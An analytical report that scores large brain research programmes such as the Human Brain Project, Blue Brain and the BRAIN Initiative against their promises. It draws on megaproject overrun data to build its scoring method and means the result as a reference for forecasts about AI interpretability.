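The largest body of data on missed promises comes from construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, then at Oxford, reported in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. He also estimated that about one in a thousand meets all three of its targets for cost, schedule and benefits, by multiplying a one-in-ten chance of meeting each (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

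That calculation is right only if the three outcomes are independent, and they aren't. In Flyvbjerg's data, each extra year of construction is associated with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher. If projects that finish on time also tend to stay on budget, more than one in a thousand will achieve all three outcomes.

Direct counts give somewhat higher figures. An undated page from Oxford's Saïd Business School, *How large are megaprojects …?*, covers 3,022 projects. Of these, 27 per cent were on budget, 2.8 per cent were on budget and on time, and 0.2 per cent, or about six projects, also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner gave later figures in a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club. Nearly 48 per cent of projects were on budget, 8.5 per cent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.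 The database held over 16,000 projects by then, so 0.5 per cent is about 80 projects.

The share of projects on budget went from 27 to 48 per cent as the database grew. The database is not freely accessible, as Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, so outsiders can't tell whether builders improved or Flyvbjerg's team added easier kinds of project. Average overruns in Flyvbjerg's data do vary by kind of project, from 24 per cent for highways to 85 per cent for dams, according to ENR, a construction magazine.

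Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked an early study of 258 transport projects by Flyvbjerg's team. They rejected its framing of low cost estimates as either error or lying, and objected to its sample and the baseline it used to measure overruns. The study compared final costs with the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget at the signing of contracts, which comes later and usually makes overruns look smaller.

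Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that they wanted to know whether decision makers had been well informed, and that they could not learn this from a budget drawn up after the decision. They agreed that their sample was probably unrepresentative, but argued that overruns were likely to be even more common than the 86 per cent they had found, because managers of bad projects have reason to withhold data. They also noted that Love's earlier study had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects. They seem to me to have had the stronger argument about how common overruns are, at least in the kinds of project both sides had sampled.

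Other countries' records are less gloomy. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman 2024) examined all 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016, using public data and the same starting point as Flyvbjerg. It found that 42 per cent were on or under budget and that the median overrun was 2.4 per cent. In Sweden, *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) found that costs rose by only about 7 per cent on average after the final go-ahead. Most of the growth came earlier. Projects that moved from early to late planning between one national plan and the next became 28 per cent more expensive on average, and the government almost never cancelled them. If the real decision came at the start of planning, the official figure understates the overrun.

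Researchers also disagree about how to measure benefits. Flyvbjerg's database uses demand in the first year of operation, and Välilä objects that this can't show whether a project was worth building. He simulated the average project under a range of assumptions about discount rates and early benefits, and it was worthwhile in 87.5 per cent of the runs. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites a separate data set of 318 industrial megaprojects, most of which might count as failures, but also cites critics who want to judge benefits over a much longer period.

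| Class | Projects | What counts as success | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects, earlier sample | 3,022 | On budget, on time, with promised benefits | 0.2% | Saïd Business School |
| Large projects, later sample | over 16,000 | On budget, on time, with promised benefits | 0.5% | Next Big Idea Club |
| Large transport projects | 258 | On budget | 14% | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
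| English major road schemes | 138 | On budget | 42% | Chapman |
| English major road schemes | 131 | Benefits at least equal to costs | 93% | Chapman |

The rate rises from 0.2 per cent in the top row to 93 per cent in the bottom row, and much of the difference comes from how success is defined. None of these figures is a sensible starting probability for the interpretability claims. The claims set no limit on cost, so a company could spend ten times its budget and still meet them. Road builders also know before they start that roads can be built, whereas nobody knows whether anyone can certify that a model has no hidden goal. Brain programmes should therefore be scored on whether the promised result appeared by the promised date, regardless of budget. This score does not measure whether a programme was worth the money.

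### The Human Genome Project as a trial of the rules

People who propose large brain programmes often compare them with the Human Genome Project. It stays out of the class because it was not a brain programme, but it is a good case for testing a scoring method.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome by 2005. Its leaders later moved the deadline up to the end of 2003, and they declared the work complete in April of that year. Their standard was to read 95 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome to 99.99 per cent accuracy, and they read 99 per cent of it. About 8 per cent of the whole genome was still missing, and other researchers did not fill in most of that until 2022. The project therefore met its written standard early, but it would count as having partly met its target if scored on the phrase "the complete human genome".

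The medical promises did much worse. In Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense …?* (2013), the science writer John Horgan quotes the New York Times reporter Nicholas Wade, who wrote in 2010 that the project's primary goal of finding the genetic roots of common diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's and then producing treatments "remains largely elusive". Horgan added that, as of 2013, no gene therapy was on commercial sale in the United States.

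That last point is out of date. American regulators have approved several gene therapies since 2017, including two for sickle-cell disease in December 2023. But scientists had worked out the molecular cause of sickle-cell disease by the 1950s, so the Genome Project deserves only limited credit for those two treatments. Geneticists have also linked thousands of DNA variants to common diseases, though most of the variants have small effects. Wade states the medical promise without a deadline or a measure of success, so it is too vague to score, although people who had expected cures for common diseases within a decade were disappointed.

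So one programme made the measurements it promised but largely disappointed those who expected it to explain disease. Horgan gives a reason to expect a wider gap between measurement and explanation in neuroscience. Biologists had deciphered the genetic code decades before the Genome Project started, whereas neuroscientists still had no agreed account of how activity in neurons represents thoughts or perceptions. The interpretability claims are more like a promise to explain disease than a promise to sequence a genome, because developers can already read every weight in a model.

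### Rules for scoring a promise

A programme's leader may promise different things in a talk, a funding proposal and a signed agreement. Talks are usually the boldest. In 2009 Henry Markram, who later led the Human Brain Project, told a TED audience that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". The main score should come from the public document on which the funder based its decision, normally the proposal or, failing that, the official launch plan. This follows Flyvbjerg's reasoning about budgets. Promises in talks go into a second count. That count matters because the interpretability forecasts come largely from essays and interviews, and nobody had to defend them before a funding panel. A signed agreement shows what the programme later undertook to do, but it doesn't change what the funder had already been told.

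The scorer also assigns each promise a type. Measurement promises are about an instrument, a recording, a map or a data set. Simulation promises are about reproducing all or part of a brain in a computer, and explanation promises are about saying how a nervous system produces behaviour or mental states. If one sentence contains two types of promise, the scorer splits it. The scorer leaves out promises of medical treatments because none of the interpretability claims resembles them.

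An invented example shows why the types of promise have to stay separate. Suppose that brain programmes made 12 measurement promises and kept 9, and made 8 explanation promises and kept 1. They would have kept 50 per cent overall, but 75 per cent of the measurement promises and 12.5 per cent of the explanation promises. If they had promised another ten maps and delivered them all, the overall rate would rise to 67 per cent, even though they had kept no more of their explanation promises.

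Each promise then gets one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Met on time | The whole promised result existed by the deadline, and outsiders could examine it |
| Met late | The whole result appeared after the deadline but by December 2026 |
| Partly met | By December 2026 the programme had reached at least half of a countable target, or the last major milestone before the result in the original document |
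| Missed | The programme achieved less than that |
| Too vague to score | Two fair-minded readers of the document could not agree on what would settle the matter |

"By 2020" means by the end of 2020, and "in ten years" means ten years from the day of the statement. A simulation has to reproduce the activity or behaviour named in the promise, since a program can run without resembling a brain in any way that matters. Horgan complained that Markram's earlier simulations could not see, hear, remember or decide, so nobody could tell whether they had captured the essential features of a brain. An explanation counts only if it predicts the results of experiments its proponents had not yet run and other laboratories confirm those predictions. These conditions are demanding, but a developer who relied on an interpretability tool would want at least as much.

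Programmes often change their goals midway, and Eliasson points out that intentional changes during planning are not bad in themselves. The original promise still goes into the main count, because a forecaster in 2026 has only the original version of the interpretability promises and can't know how they will change. The revised goal is scored in a separate column. If a funder cancels the programme, the promise counts as missed whatever the reason, just as the interpretability claims fail if nobody has published a qualifying test in time. A promise counts once per programme, however often its leader repeated it, so that a few people who repeat their promises often don't dominate the result.

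Neither a programme's leaders nor their rivals should judge whether it kept its promises. When Horgan criticised the Human Brain Project, Markram called his views "nonsense" and described the project's proposal as probably the most rigorously reviewed in the history of grants. Four years earlier, Markram had called IBM's cat-brain model a "scam". No one in the dispute over megaprojects is disinterested either. Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company, Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, and Välilä works for the European Investment Bank. Ideally, two people with no stake in a programme would score it independently, using the same documents, and publish their disagreements. A single scorer can at least name the document and the evidence behind each score, so that others can repeat the scoring. Official reviews by funders count as evidence, but funders have reasons to call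 a programme a success.

### A promise too vague to score: the Decade of the Brain

The US Congress named the 1990s the Decade of the Brain after lobbying by the Society for Neuroscience. The designation would fail the inclusion rule because it had no programme budget of its own and began before 2000. It is still a useful test of the scoring rules because it had official backing and an end date, and many people remember it as a promise about understanding the brain.

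The document to score is President George Bush's proclamation. Scientific American describes its goal as boosting public awareness of brain research and support for it, which is not a measurement, a simulation or an explanation. The proclamation set no targets for how many people should know more by 1999, what they should know or how much extra money Congress should provide. A supporter could cite any rise in research funding and call the decade a success. Wiesel called the whole thing "foolish", and a critic could argue that scientists still did not understand the brain, but the proclamation had not promised that they would. Because the supporter and the critic could agree on every fact about the 1990s and still disagree about the score, the outcome is "too vague to score".

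A promise too vague to score goes into a separate tally and doesn't count towards the share of promises kept. Scoring it as kept would reward vagueness, and scoring it as missed would hold people to a claim they never made. The tally should appear beside the share, because otherwise a programme that kept its one precise promise but made nine vague ones would appear to have a perfect record.

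## Scoring the promise to simulate a brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which ran at the same time for ten years. He started Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, with an IBM supercomputer and the eventual aim of copying a human brain in software. He was cautious about dates at first, and conceded in Boston University's *Mind over matter*, from 2006, that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime".

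By early 2008 Markram's team had built a model of a cortical column, a cylinder of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide, out of 10,000 simulated neurons. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, quotes him as saying "Now we just have to scale it up". In July 2009 he told a TED conference, in a talk titled *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), that his mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain and that the project was already scaling up to reach it. He ended by saying "We can do it within 10 years", and added that if his team succeeded it would send a hologram to address the audience.

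### From a TED talk to a billion-euro programme

The following year Markram and his partners applied to a European Union scheme for very large research projects, known as flagships. In their October 2010 proposal for the Human Brain Project, they said their main goal was to "pave the way" for simulating the complete human brain, a weaker commitment than the one in the talk. They also planned to build an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations a second.

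Six projects reached the final round, and two would each win up to €1 billion over ten years. During the contest, Markram (2012) published a dated chart in Scientific American, which ran from the 10,000-neuron column of 2008 to a block of 100 columns in 2011, a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain in 2023.

The formal goal statement of 2012, reprinted in the Human Brain Project's closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, has no such dates. According to the statement, the project "should lay the technical foundations" for a new, computer-based kind of brain research, bring together data from different disciplines, and catalyse a community effort towards a new understanding of the brain, new treatments and brain-like computers. The abstract of the full 2012 report, reposted on a blog as *Abstract The HBP Report (human Brain Project), Europa* (2013), proposes an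 integrated system of research platforms costing €1,190 million over ten years, with €643 million from the European Commission.

The Commission chose the project in January 2013, and work began that October. Within months, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee had cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain supports abilities such as memory and language. Eighteen laboratories left the project. In July 2014 more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter asking it to reconsider the project, and more than 750 people eventually signed.

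The project's board agreed to mediation, and in February 2015 it voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger body. In March, the mediation committee told the project to pick a few objectives it could achieve in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and describe its aims "clearly and faithfully". Simulation remained one of its aims. In September, the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared slides for its funders that included a "working simulation of the brain", and FLAG-ERA (2017), a network of European research funders, still listed "Simulate the brain" as an official objective.

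In late 2015 the European Commission still expected the project to cost about €1 billion. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) put the Commission's grant for the last three years at €150 million, for a narrower programme on brain networks, consciousness and artificial neural networks. By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a history that first appeared in Nature. Total funding was about half the amount in the 2012 plan, and the EU's contribution was 63 per cent of what the plan had asked of the Commission.

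Blue Brain continued separately at EPFL until December 2024. By 2023 its researchers had modelled a larger area of rat cortex with about 4.2 million neurons, roughly 2 per cent of the number in a rat's brain. After the project ended, its models and software passed to a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute. By then the target date for simulating a human brain was much later than the original one.

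| Date of statement | When Markram or Blue Brain expected a simulated human brain |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Possibly not "in our lifetime" |
| July 2009 | By July 2019 |
| June 2012 | 2023 |
| By April 2021 | 2050 |

The last row comes from *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021) by Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who belonged to the Human Brain Project and criticised it for years. In the 12 years after the TED talk, the finishing date slipped by 31 years.

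### Rebuilding a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex

Markram and more than 80 colleagues published Blue Brain's best-known result in the journal Cell in October 2015. They had modelled about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that processes touch in a two-week-old rat. Markram put the human brain at 89 billion neurons, about 2.9 million times as many.

The team started from measurements. For almost two decades, Markram's laboratory had used fine glass pipettes to record the voltage of single neurons in living slices of rat brain. The researchers had also traced the branches of hundreds of neurons in three dimensions, and they counted cells in stained tissue to learn how many each layer contained. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, and into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour together.

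Next the team filled the volume with simulated neurons in the measured proportions. Real neurons fire because electric current passes through pores called ion channels. The team adjusted the channels in each type of model neuron until its voltage resembled the recordings.

The team then had to wire the neurons together, but nobody had measured the wiring. In his 2012 article, Markram had agreed with critics that the full web of connections could not be measured and said his team would infer most of it from rules. The computer found every place where an output branch of one neuron passed close enough to another neuron to form a synapse, the junction through which neurons signal to each other. This gave far more contacts than real tissue has, so the team deleted most of them, using rules that matched the density of contacts and the number of synapses per connected pair to experimental values.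 About 8 million connections remained, made up of 37 million synapses.

The researchers also inferred the strengths of most synapses. Fifty-five types of neuron allow 3,025 (55 × 55) pairings of a sending type with a receiving type, and experimenters had measured only a small fraction of them. The researchers worked out general rules from the measured pairings and applied them to the rest.

Finally, a supercomputer calculated the activity of all 31,000 neurons step by step, and the team compared the simulated activity with experiments. The model reproduced a range of results from brain slices and living animals without further tuning. It also switched sharply between two states. When the simulated fluid around the cells had a high level of calcium, as in many slice experiments, the neurons fired together in bursts, and at lower levels they fired more independently. Nobody had programmed this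 switch into the model, which is some evidence that the rules captured real features of the tissue.

The evidence is limited, however. The model could not learn, lacked blood vessels and non-neuronal cells, and was not connected to a body. Frégnac objects that the data came largely from brain slices at room temperature, with no link to behaviour or perception. He adds that other researchers had already produced similar waves of activity with much simpler models. If crude and detailed models both produce the waves, the waves are weak evidence that the details are right.

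Frégnac also draws on a 2015 review by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice. On his reading, they showed that much of the model's detail was probably irrelevant to some of its key predictions, because certain parameters controlling how easily the network became active came from simpler models of how synapses release neurotransmitters. Koch and Buice proposed an imitation game in which a trained observer would try to distinguish recordings of real and simulated brains. Frégnac thinks even that test could be too easy, since different combinations of excitation and inhibition can make a neuron fire in the same pattern.

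### What the Human Brain Project delivered

The project's most solid product is an atlas of the human brain. Its researchers cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and marked where the arrangement of cells changed. They mapped more than 200 areas. Because the atlas combines several brains, it accounts for differences between people by giving the probability that a point belongs to an area.

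The atlas is part of EBRAINS, an online service for neuroscientists that also offers over 1,000 data sets, 250 models and computing time. EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions in September 2023. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the official review, warns that the project's usage figures may be biased and that the exact number of users from outside the consortium was missing. The Commission has since granted EBRAINS €38 million to run until 2026, after turning down an earlier application.

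The project also developed two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose hardware imitates networks of firing neurons. Several groups in the project worked together to simulate a small cortical circuit at the speed of a living one, each using different hardware. The SpiNNaker version reached that speed first, in 2020, and versions on conventional supercomputers and graphics chips later did the same with newer technology. A spin-off company is now commercialising SpiNNaker's successor.

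The simulations closest to medical use came from Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University. When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where seizures begin, but they have to find it first. Jirsa's group divides a scan of the patient's brain into regions, estimates the connections between them and gives each region equations for its average activity. The researchers then adjust how excitable each region is until the simulated seizures resemble the patient's own, and test operations on the model.

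These models contain no individual neurons, so they are very different from the detailed reconstruction Markram promised. Pipa and colleagues call personalised modelling "an unforeseen but pivotal advancement", so it counts as an achievement of the project but not as a successful forecast.

In June 2019 Jirsa and his colleagues started EPINOV, a clinical trial with 356 patients, to test whether the models improve the success rate of surgery. EBRAINS reported that Jirsa presented first insights in December 2025 and that his colleague Huifang Wang described two cases. In the second, by its account, the model indicated that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue. Nobody performed that smaller operation, so the case cannot confirm the prediction. EBRAINS gave no success rates for the whole trial, which are needed to judge whether the models help patients.

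No one in the project simulated a whole human brain in cellular detail. The project's leaders called "large-scale, detailed brain simulations" the "original aim" in their closing report, and presented better access to supercomputers as a step towards that aim.

### A favourable assessment and its terms of reference

Pipa and colleagues credit the project with "impressive results" and a transformative impact on several fields. The Commission, which had funded the project for ten years, appointed the five of them as an expert panel. All five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and Commission officials helped them. They relied mainly on the project's own reports and brochures, earlier official reviews, and interviews with people inside the consortium. The three interviewees they name all had leading roles in it.

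The panel's instructions matter more than its composition, because they required it to judge success against the project's own objectives and the general objectives of the flagship scheme. The panel took the project's specific objective to be a computing infrastructure through which neuroscientists could share, analyse and model data, so it did not have to decide whether anyone had simulated a human brain by a particular year. The project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, notably those counting institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it, but such counts cannot show whether neuroscientists understand the brain better.

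The panel's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise because of who appointed it. Pipa and colleagues write that work to connect the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is "still in its early phase" and that a platform for sharing patient data has seen limited use. They describe the project's research on brain-inspired AI as "quite fragmented, without a clear coherence". They also write that understanding the human brain is as formidable a challenge now as it was in 2013.

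Critics make similar complaints about the whole project. Frégnac told Scientific American that the project's output had become "fragmented and mosaic-like" and that he saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the 2014 letter, said he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a project that lasted more than ten years. David Hansel, who never belonged to the project, complained that it lacked a list of reasonable questions to answer.

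These critics were not neutral either. Some had lost the argument over the project's direction, and Frégnac complained that it had taken most of Europe's supranational funding for brain science. But the project's supporters concede some of the same points. Jirsa said in 2023 that the robotics work still had "zero link" to the clinical work. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, nevertheless considers EBRAINS a valuable tool. The panel mostly judged the project as infrastructure, while the critics mostly judged it as a scientific explanation, so both can be right.

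### Missed by the talk, met by the proposal

The project failed by the standard of Markram's 2009 talk. Neither Blue Brain nor the Human Brain Project had a detailed model of the human brain by July 2019, and neither has one now. The audience had good reason to hear a promise with a deadline, because Markram opened by calling the human brain his mission and saying that the work was already scaling up to reach it. A defender could still read his claim as a statement about what was possible, since he said "can" and then "if we do succeed".

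The 2023 date in the 2012 article gets the same score. Neither programme reached even the last milestone before the human brain, a simulation of a complete rodent brain, so "partly met" would be too generous.

Judged by the 2012 statement and report, the project kept its main promise. The consortium proposed a system of research platforms within ten years, and outsiders could use EBRAINS before the project ended. The first grant agreement also set an earlier deadline for first versions of six platforms, which CORDIS, the Commission's database of research grants, lists as a goal for the opening phase of up to 36 months. The project launched all six in 2016, within that limit. A stricter scorer who emphasised the word "integrated" could lower the score to "partly met", because some of the platforms were only weakly connected.

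The rest of the 2012 proposal is too vague to score. Pipa and colleagues report that the brain simulation platform was to build models at several levels, "starting from the mouse up to the human brain". Jirsa's models cover a whole human brain region by region, so a fair-minded reader could consider this promise kept, or missed if they expected models of neurons. The statement about a new understanding is similarly vague, because the consortium promised only to catalyse "a community effort" to achieve one. The count excludes the medical promises and the consortium's brain-like computers, which are not a measurement, a simulation or an explanation.

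| Programme and source | Promise | Type | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main count** | | | | |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 proposal | An integrated system of research platforms | Measurement | September 2023 | Met on time |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 proposal | Simulations from mouse to human brain | Simulation | September 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 proposal | A community effort towards a new understanding | Explanation | September 2023 | Too vague to score |
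| **Talks and articles** | | | | |
| Blue Brain, 2009 talk | A detailed model of the human brain | Simulation | July 2019 | Missed |
| Human Brain Project, 2012 article | A complete simulated human brain | Simulation | End of 2023 | Missed |

The platforms count as a measurement promise because they are a scientific instrument for storing, mapping and analysing data. After mediation, the project adopted the goal of building a European infrastructure for brain research. That goal also counts as met on time, in the separate column for revised goals.

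The verdicts differ because Markram told the public that he would build a brain, whereas the consortium told its funder that it would build tools. Frégnac traces the change to the last stage of the flagship competition, before the money arrived, when Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier gave more prominence to computing technology to suit the scheme. In a 2011 interview that Frégnac quotes, Markram said that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, more like a telescope that scientists book for half a day. Yet the chart with 2023 on it appeared the following year. Someone who read only the proposal would have expected far less than someone who had seen the talk or the article.

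### Why nobody simulated a brain

Missing data is probably the main reason the targets were missed. Markram wrote in 2012 that petaflop computers were powerful enough to simulate a rat's brain of 200 million neurons in cellular detail. Such computers already existed, so by his estimate lack of computing power did not prevent the rodent brain simulation he had scheduled for 2014. The team lacked measurements of most connections and of the strengths of most synapses, along with the software and labour to fill the gaps by rule. Simulating the human brain also required an exascale machine, a thousand times faster than a petaflop computer. Europe did not have one until 2025, so computing power was a second obstacle to that target.

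The project also had no agreed test of success. Its members had proposed a "litmus test" in 2010, comparing the behaviour of model neurons, circuits and brains with the vast body of experimental data. They did not specify which experiments the model had to match, how closely, or who would decide. Frégnac contrasts this with the Moon landings, where success meant bringing the astronauts home safely. Without a similar test, each new simulation looked like progress, and nobody could tell how much work remained. Markram said in 2020 that even in the worst case, his team would at least learn that what it had put into the model "was not enough".

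Bad management, which one commenter blamed in the 2022 forum argument about interpretability, explains only part of the Human Brain Project's failure. Poor governance drove away laboratories, used up much of the first two years and left the platforms "rather independent" of one another, in the words of Katrin Amunts, who later became the project's scientific director. But Blue Brain had no comparable revolt, kept its founder and had steady Swiss funding for years, and it did not simulate a human brain or even a rodent brain. Blue Brain's budget was much smaller, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a well-run Human Brain Project would also have missed the 2023 date.

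Incentives help explain why anyone announced such a date. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have been funded "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Frégnac blames the overpromising on the extreme competition for a prize of up to a billion euros. He thinks the ten-year horizon was also useful, because it assured funders that they would live to see the result and left time for a breakthrough to rescue the plan. The flagship contest cannot explain the TED talk, which came a year before the first proposal, though Blue Brain also needed supporters.

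After investing heavily, the Commission also had a reason to see the project succeed. Frégnac writes that such a programme is "doomed to succeed", even if the result is far from the original hope, and that some of the Commission officials overseeing it shared this view.

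## Scoring the promises to record and map brains

Most of the other large programmes promised to record brain activity or map brain structure, and several set numerical targets. They should be easier to score than the Human Brain Project, because it is easier to check whether somebody has recorded 100,000 neurons than whether a simulation resembles a brain. Several of their founding documents promise both measurements and explanations, so we can also test the common belief that brain researchers deliver the measurements they promise but not the explanations.

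### Recording a million neurons at once

The American BRAIN Initiative began as a proposal by a few scientists who met at a workshop in England in September 2011. In a white paper, *The Whole Brain Activity Map*, Paul Alivisatos, George Church, Ralph Greenspan, Michael Roukes and Rafael Yuste said their ultimate goal was to map the patterns in which neurons fire throughout the human brain. They expected the map to "reveal the brain's code". Microscopes of the time could record up to about 1,000 neurons at once. *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012) turned the plan into an international effort to reconstruct "the full record of neural activity across complete neural circuits".

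*The Brain Activity Map* (Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues, March 2013) gave a timetable a few weeks before President Barack Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative.

| Neurons monitored at once | Due | What researchers had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands (monitored or controlled) | March 2018 | About 100,000 in larval zebrafish in 2013 |
| At least ten times as many | March 2023 | 1,065,289 in mouse cortex in August 2021 |
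| 1 million, "with markedly reduced invasiveness" | March 2028 | The number in 2021, but only after major surgery |

Alivisatos and colleagues did not tie the first two targets to a particular animal, so the five-year target was trivial for zebrafish larvae but demanding for mice. According to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, microscopists in 2013 could already record about 100,000 neurons in the larvae, which are tiny and transparent, with each complete image taking 1.25 seconds. In mice, they could record hundreds to thousands of neurons, and electrodes could record about 250.

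The record in mice came from Rockefeller University and was reported in *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (Demas, Manley and colleagues, 2021). The mice had an added gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires and calcium enters it. An infrared laser makes the protein glow only where the beam is focused. An ordinary microscope of this kind moves a single focus through the tissue point by point, which is too slow for a large volume.

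The Rockefeller team split each laser pulse into 30 copies and focused them at 30 depths, about 16 micrometres apart. Mirrors delayed each copy by 6.7 billionths of a second after the one before, roughly as long as the protein glows, so the depth the light came from could be determined from its arrival time. Thirty delays total 201 billionths of a second, which just fits into the 213 billionths between pulses. The microscope therefore scans a block half a millimetre deep in the time it takes to scan a single layer. The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain* reports that earlier attempts to split and delay a beam had captured only 12,000 neurons.

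The million-neuron recording lasted nine minutes and covered the upper layers of both halves of the cortex. It left out a great deal:

- A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the recording included around 1.5 per cent of them. It did not reach the deepest layers of the cortex or anything below it.
- Only excitatory neurons carried the glowing protein. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, were invisible.
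- The microscope sampled each neuron 2.2 times a second. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, and the glow takes hundreds of thousandths to fade, so several impulses blur into one signal.
- Software decided what counted as a neuron. It started from the number of cells expected in that volume of cortex and kept those with a clear enough signal.

The slow sampling also limits what anyone can infer. Nine minutes at 2.2 samples a second gives about 1,190 measurements of each neuron. A researcher who wants to estimate how strongly every other neuron influences a particular one, and assumes that the influences simply add up, has about a million unknowns and only 1,190 equations. Further assumptions can shrink the problem, but the researcher cannot tell from the recording which assumptions are right.

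Larger recordings have not made the activity look simpler either. In a smaller run, Demas and colleagues could link about 60 per cent of 207,030 neurons to touches on the whiskers, images or the animal's own movements. Several of the same researchers later analysed recordings of a million neurons in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024). They found that 16 patterns related to behaviour accounted for half of the variation in activity. The other half consisted of patterns with no obvious link to behaviour, and the team found more of these as it included more neurons. This is close to what Paul Allen meant by the complexity brake, though the extra patterns could also be where the interesting mental processes are.

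Yuste told Science Media Centre Spain that researchers have fulfilled the initiative's original slogan, "to record all the activity of all neurons", in zebrafish larvae and in hydra, a small freshwater animal. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with every impulse resolved. The two claims differ mostly because calcium imaging, which covers nearly the whole brain of a zebrafish larva, is too slow to separate single impulses. Google Research (2025) describes one such data set with roughly 70,000 neurons. Methods that can separate single impulses reach several thousand neurons with electrodes and tens of thousands with voltage-sensitive dyes or proteins.

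The International Brain Laboratory (2025) recorded over half a million neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain. It pooled recordings from many mice in 12 laboratories, so the total does not count towards a target for neurons recorded simultaneously.

Researchers met the ten-year target about 19 months early, judging by the wording of the sentence that sets the timetable. But elsewhere in the article, Alivisatos and colleagues asked for "cellular and millisecond resolution". If that condition applies to the timetable, researchers have reached only the five-year step, and the score drops to partly met. The million-neuron target is not due until March 2028. Demas and colleagues reached a million neurons by replacing part of each mouse's skull with a window up to 8 millimetres across, which is hard to describe as markedly less invasive.

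The white paper also described the technical barriers to mapping activity as "much closer to being solved" than those to mapping wiring. Wiring maps of ever-larger brains are now becoming feasible, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in the same brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. Leading experts thus misjudged which measurement was nearer, even though they were right about the number of neurons.

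### The BRAIN Initiative's ten-year plan

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked 15 scientists, three of whom had signed the March 2013 article, to turn the initiative into a plan, published as *BRAIN 2025* (2014). The main count comes from this plan because NIH used it to guide its spending. The March 2013 article is grouped with the talks and other articles.

The plan has seven goals. The first six are a census of cell types, wiring maps, recordings of activity, tools for controlling neurons, theories of how brains work, and studies of human brains. The seventh is to combine these to explain how neural activity becomes thought, emotion, perception and action. The work was to run for ten years from October 2015, with the first five years mainly for building tools and the next five mainly for using them to make discoveries.

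The working group recommended raising NIH's spending to $400 million a year by 2020 and then spending $500 million a year through 2025, or $2.5 billion over the second five years. Congress provided about $2.6 billion in that period, so money does not explain the results. The funding was uneven, however, peaking at about $680 million in 2023 and falling to about $321 million in 2025. A special fund that Congress created in 2016 to pay part of the cost ends with the 2026 fiscal year.

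Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed* lists a census of cell types, "starting with mice", among the milestones for the first five years. In 2017 NIH set up a network of laboratories for the census. NIH planned to invest $250 million over five years, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, and promised an open three-dimensional atlas of the cells in a mouse brain. Researchers sorted cells mainly by which genes were active in them, then worked out where each type sits. They published a draft atlas of the human brain in October 2023 and an atlas of the whole mouse brain, with about 5,300 groups of cells, that December. The mouse census arrived more than three years after the plan's first phase ended, so the promise counts as met, but late. The census does not cover what most of the cell types do, but this does not affect the score because nobody had promised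 it by 2020.

Cheaper and sharper brain mapping was another milestone for the same phase. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But the milestone set no figure, so a fall to $10,000 would have met it equally well. Like the Decade of the Brain's aim of raising public awareness, it is too vague to score.

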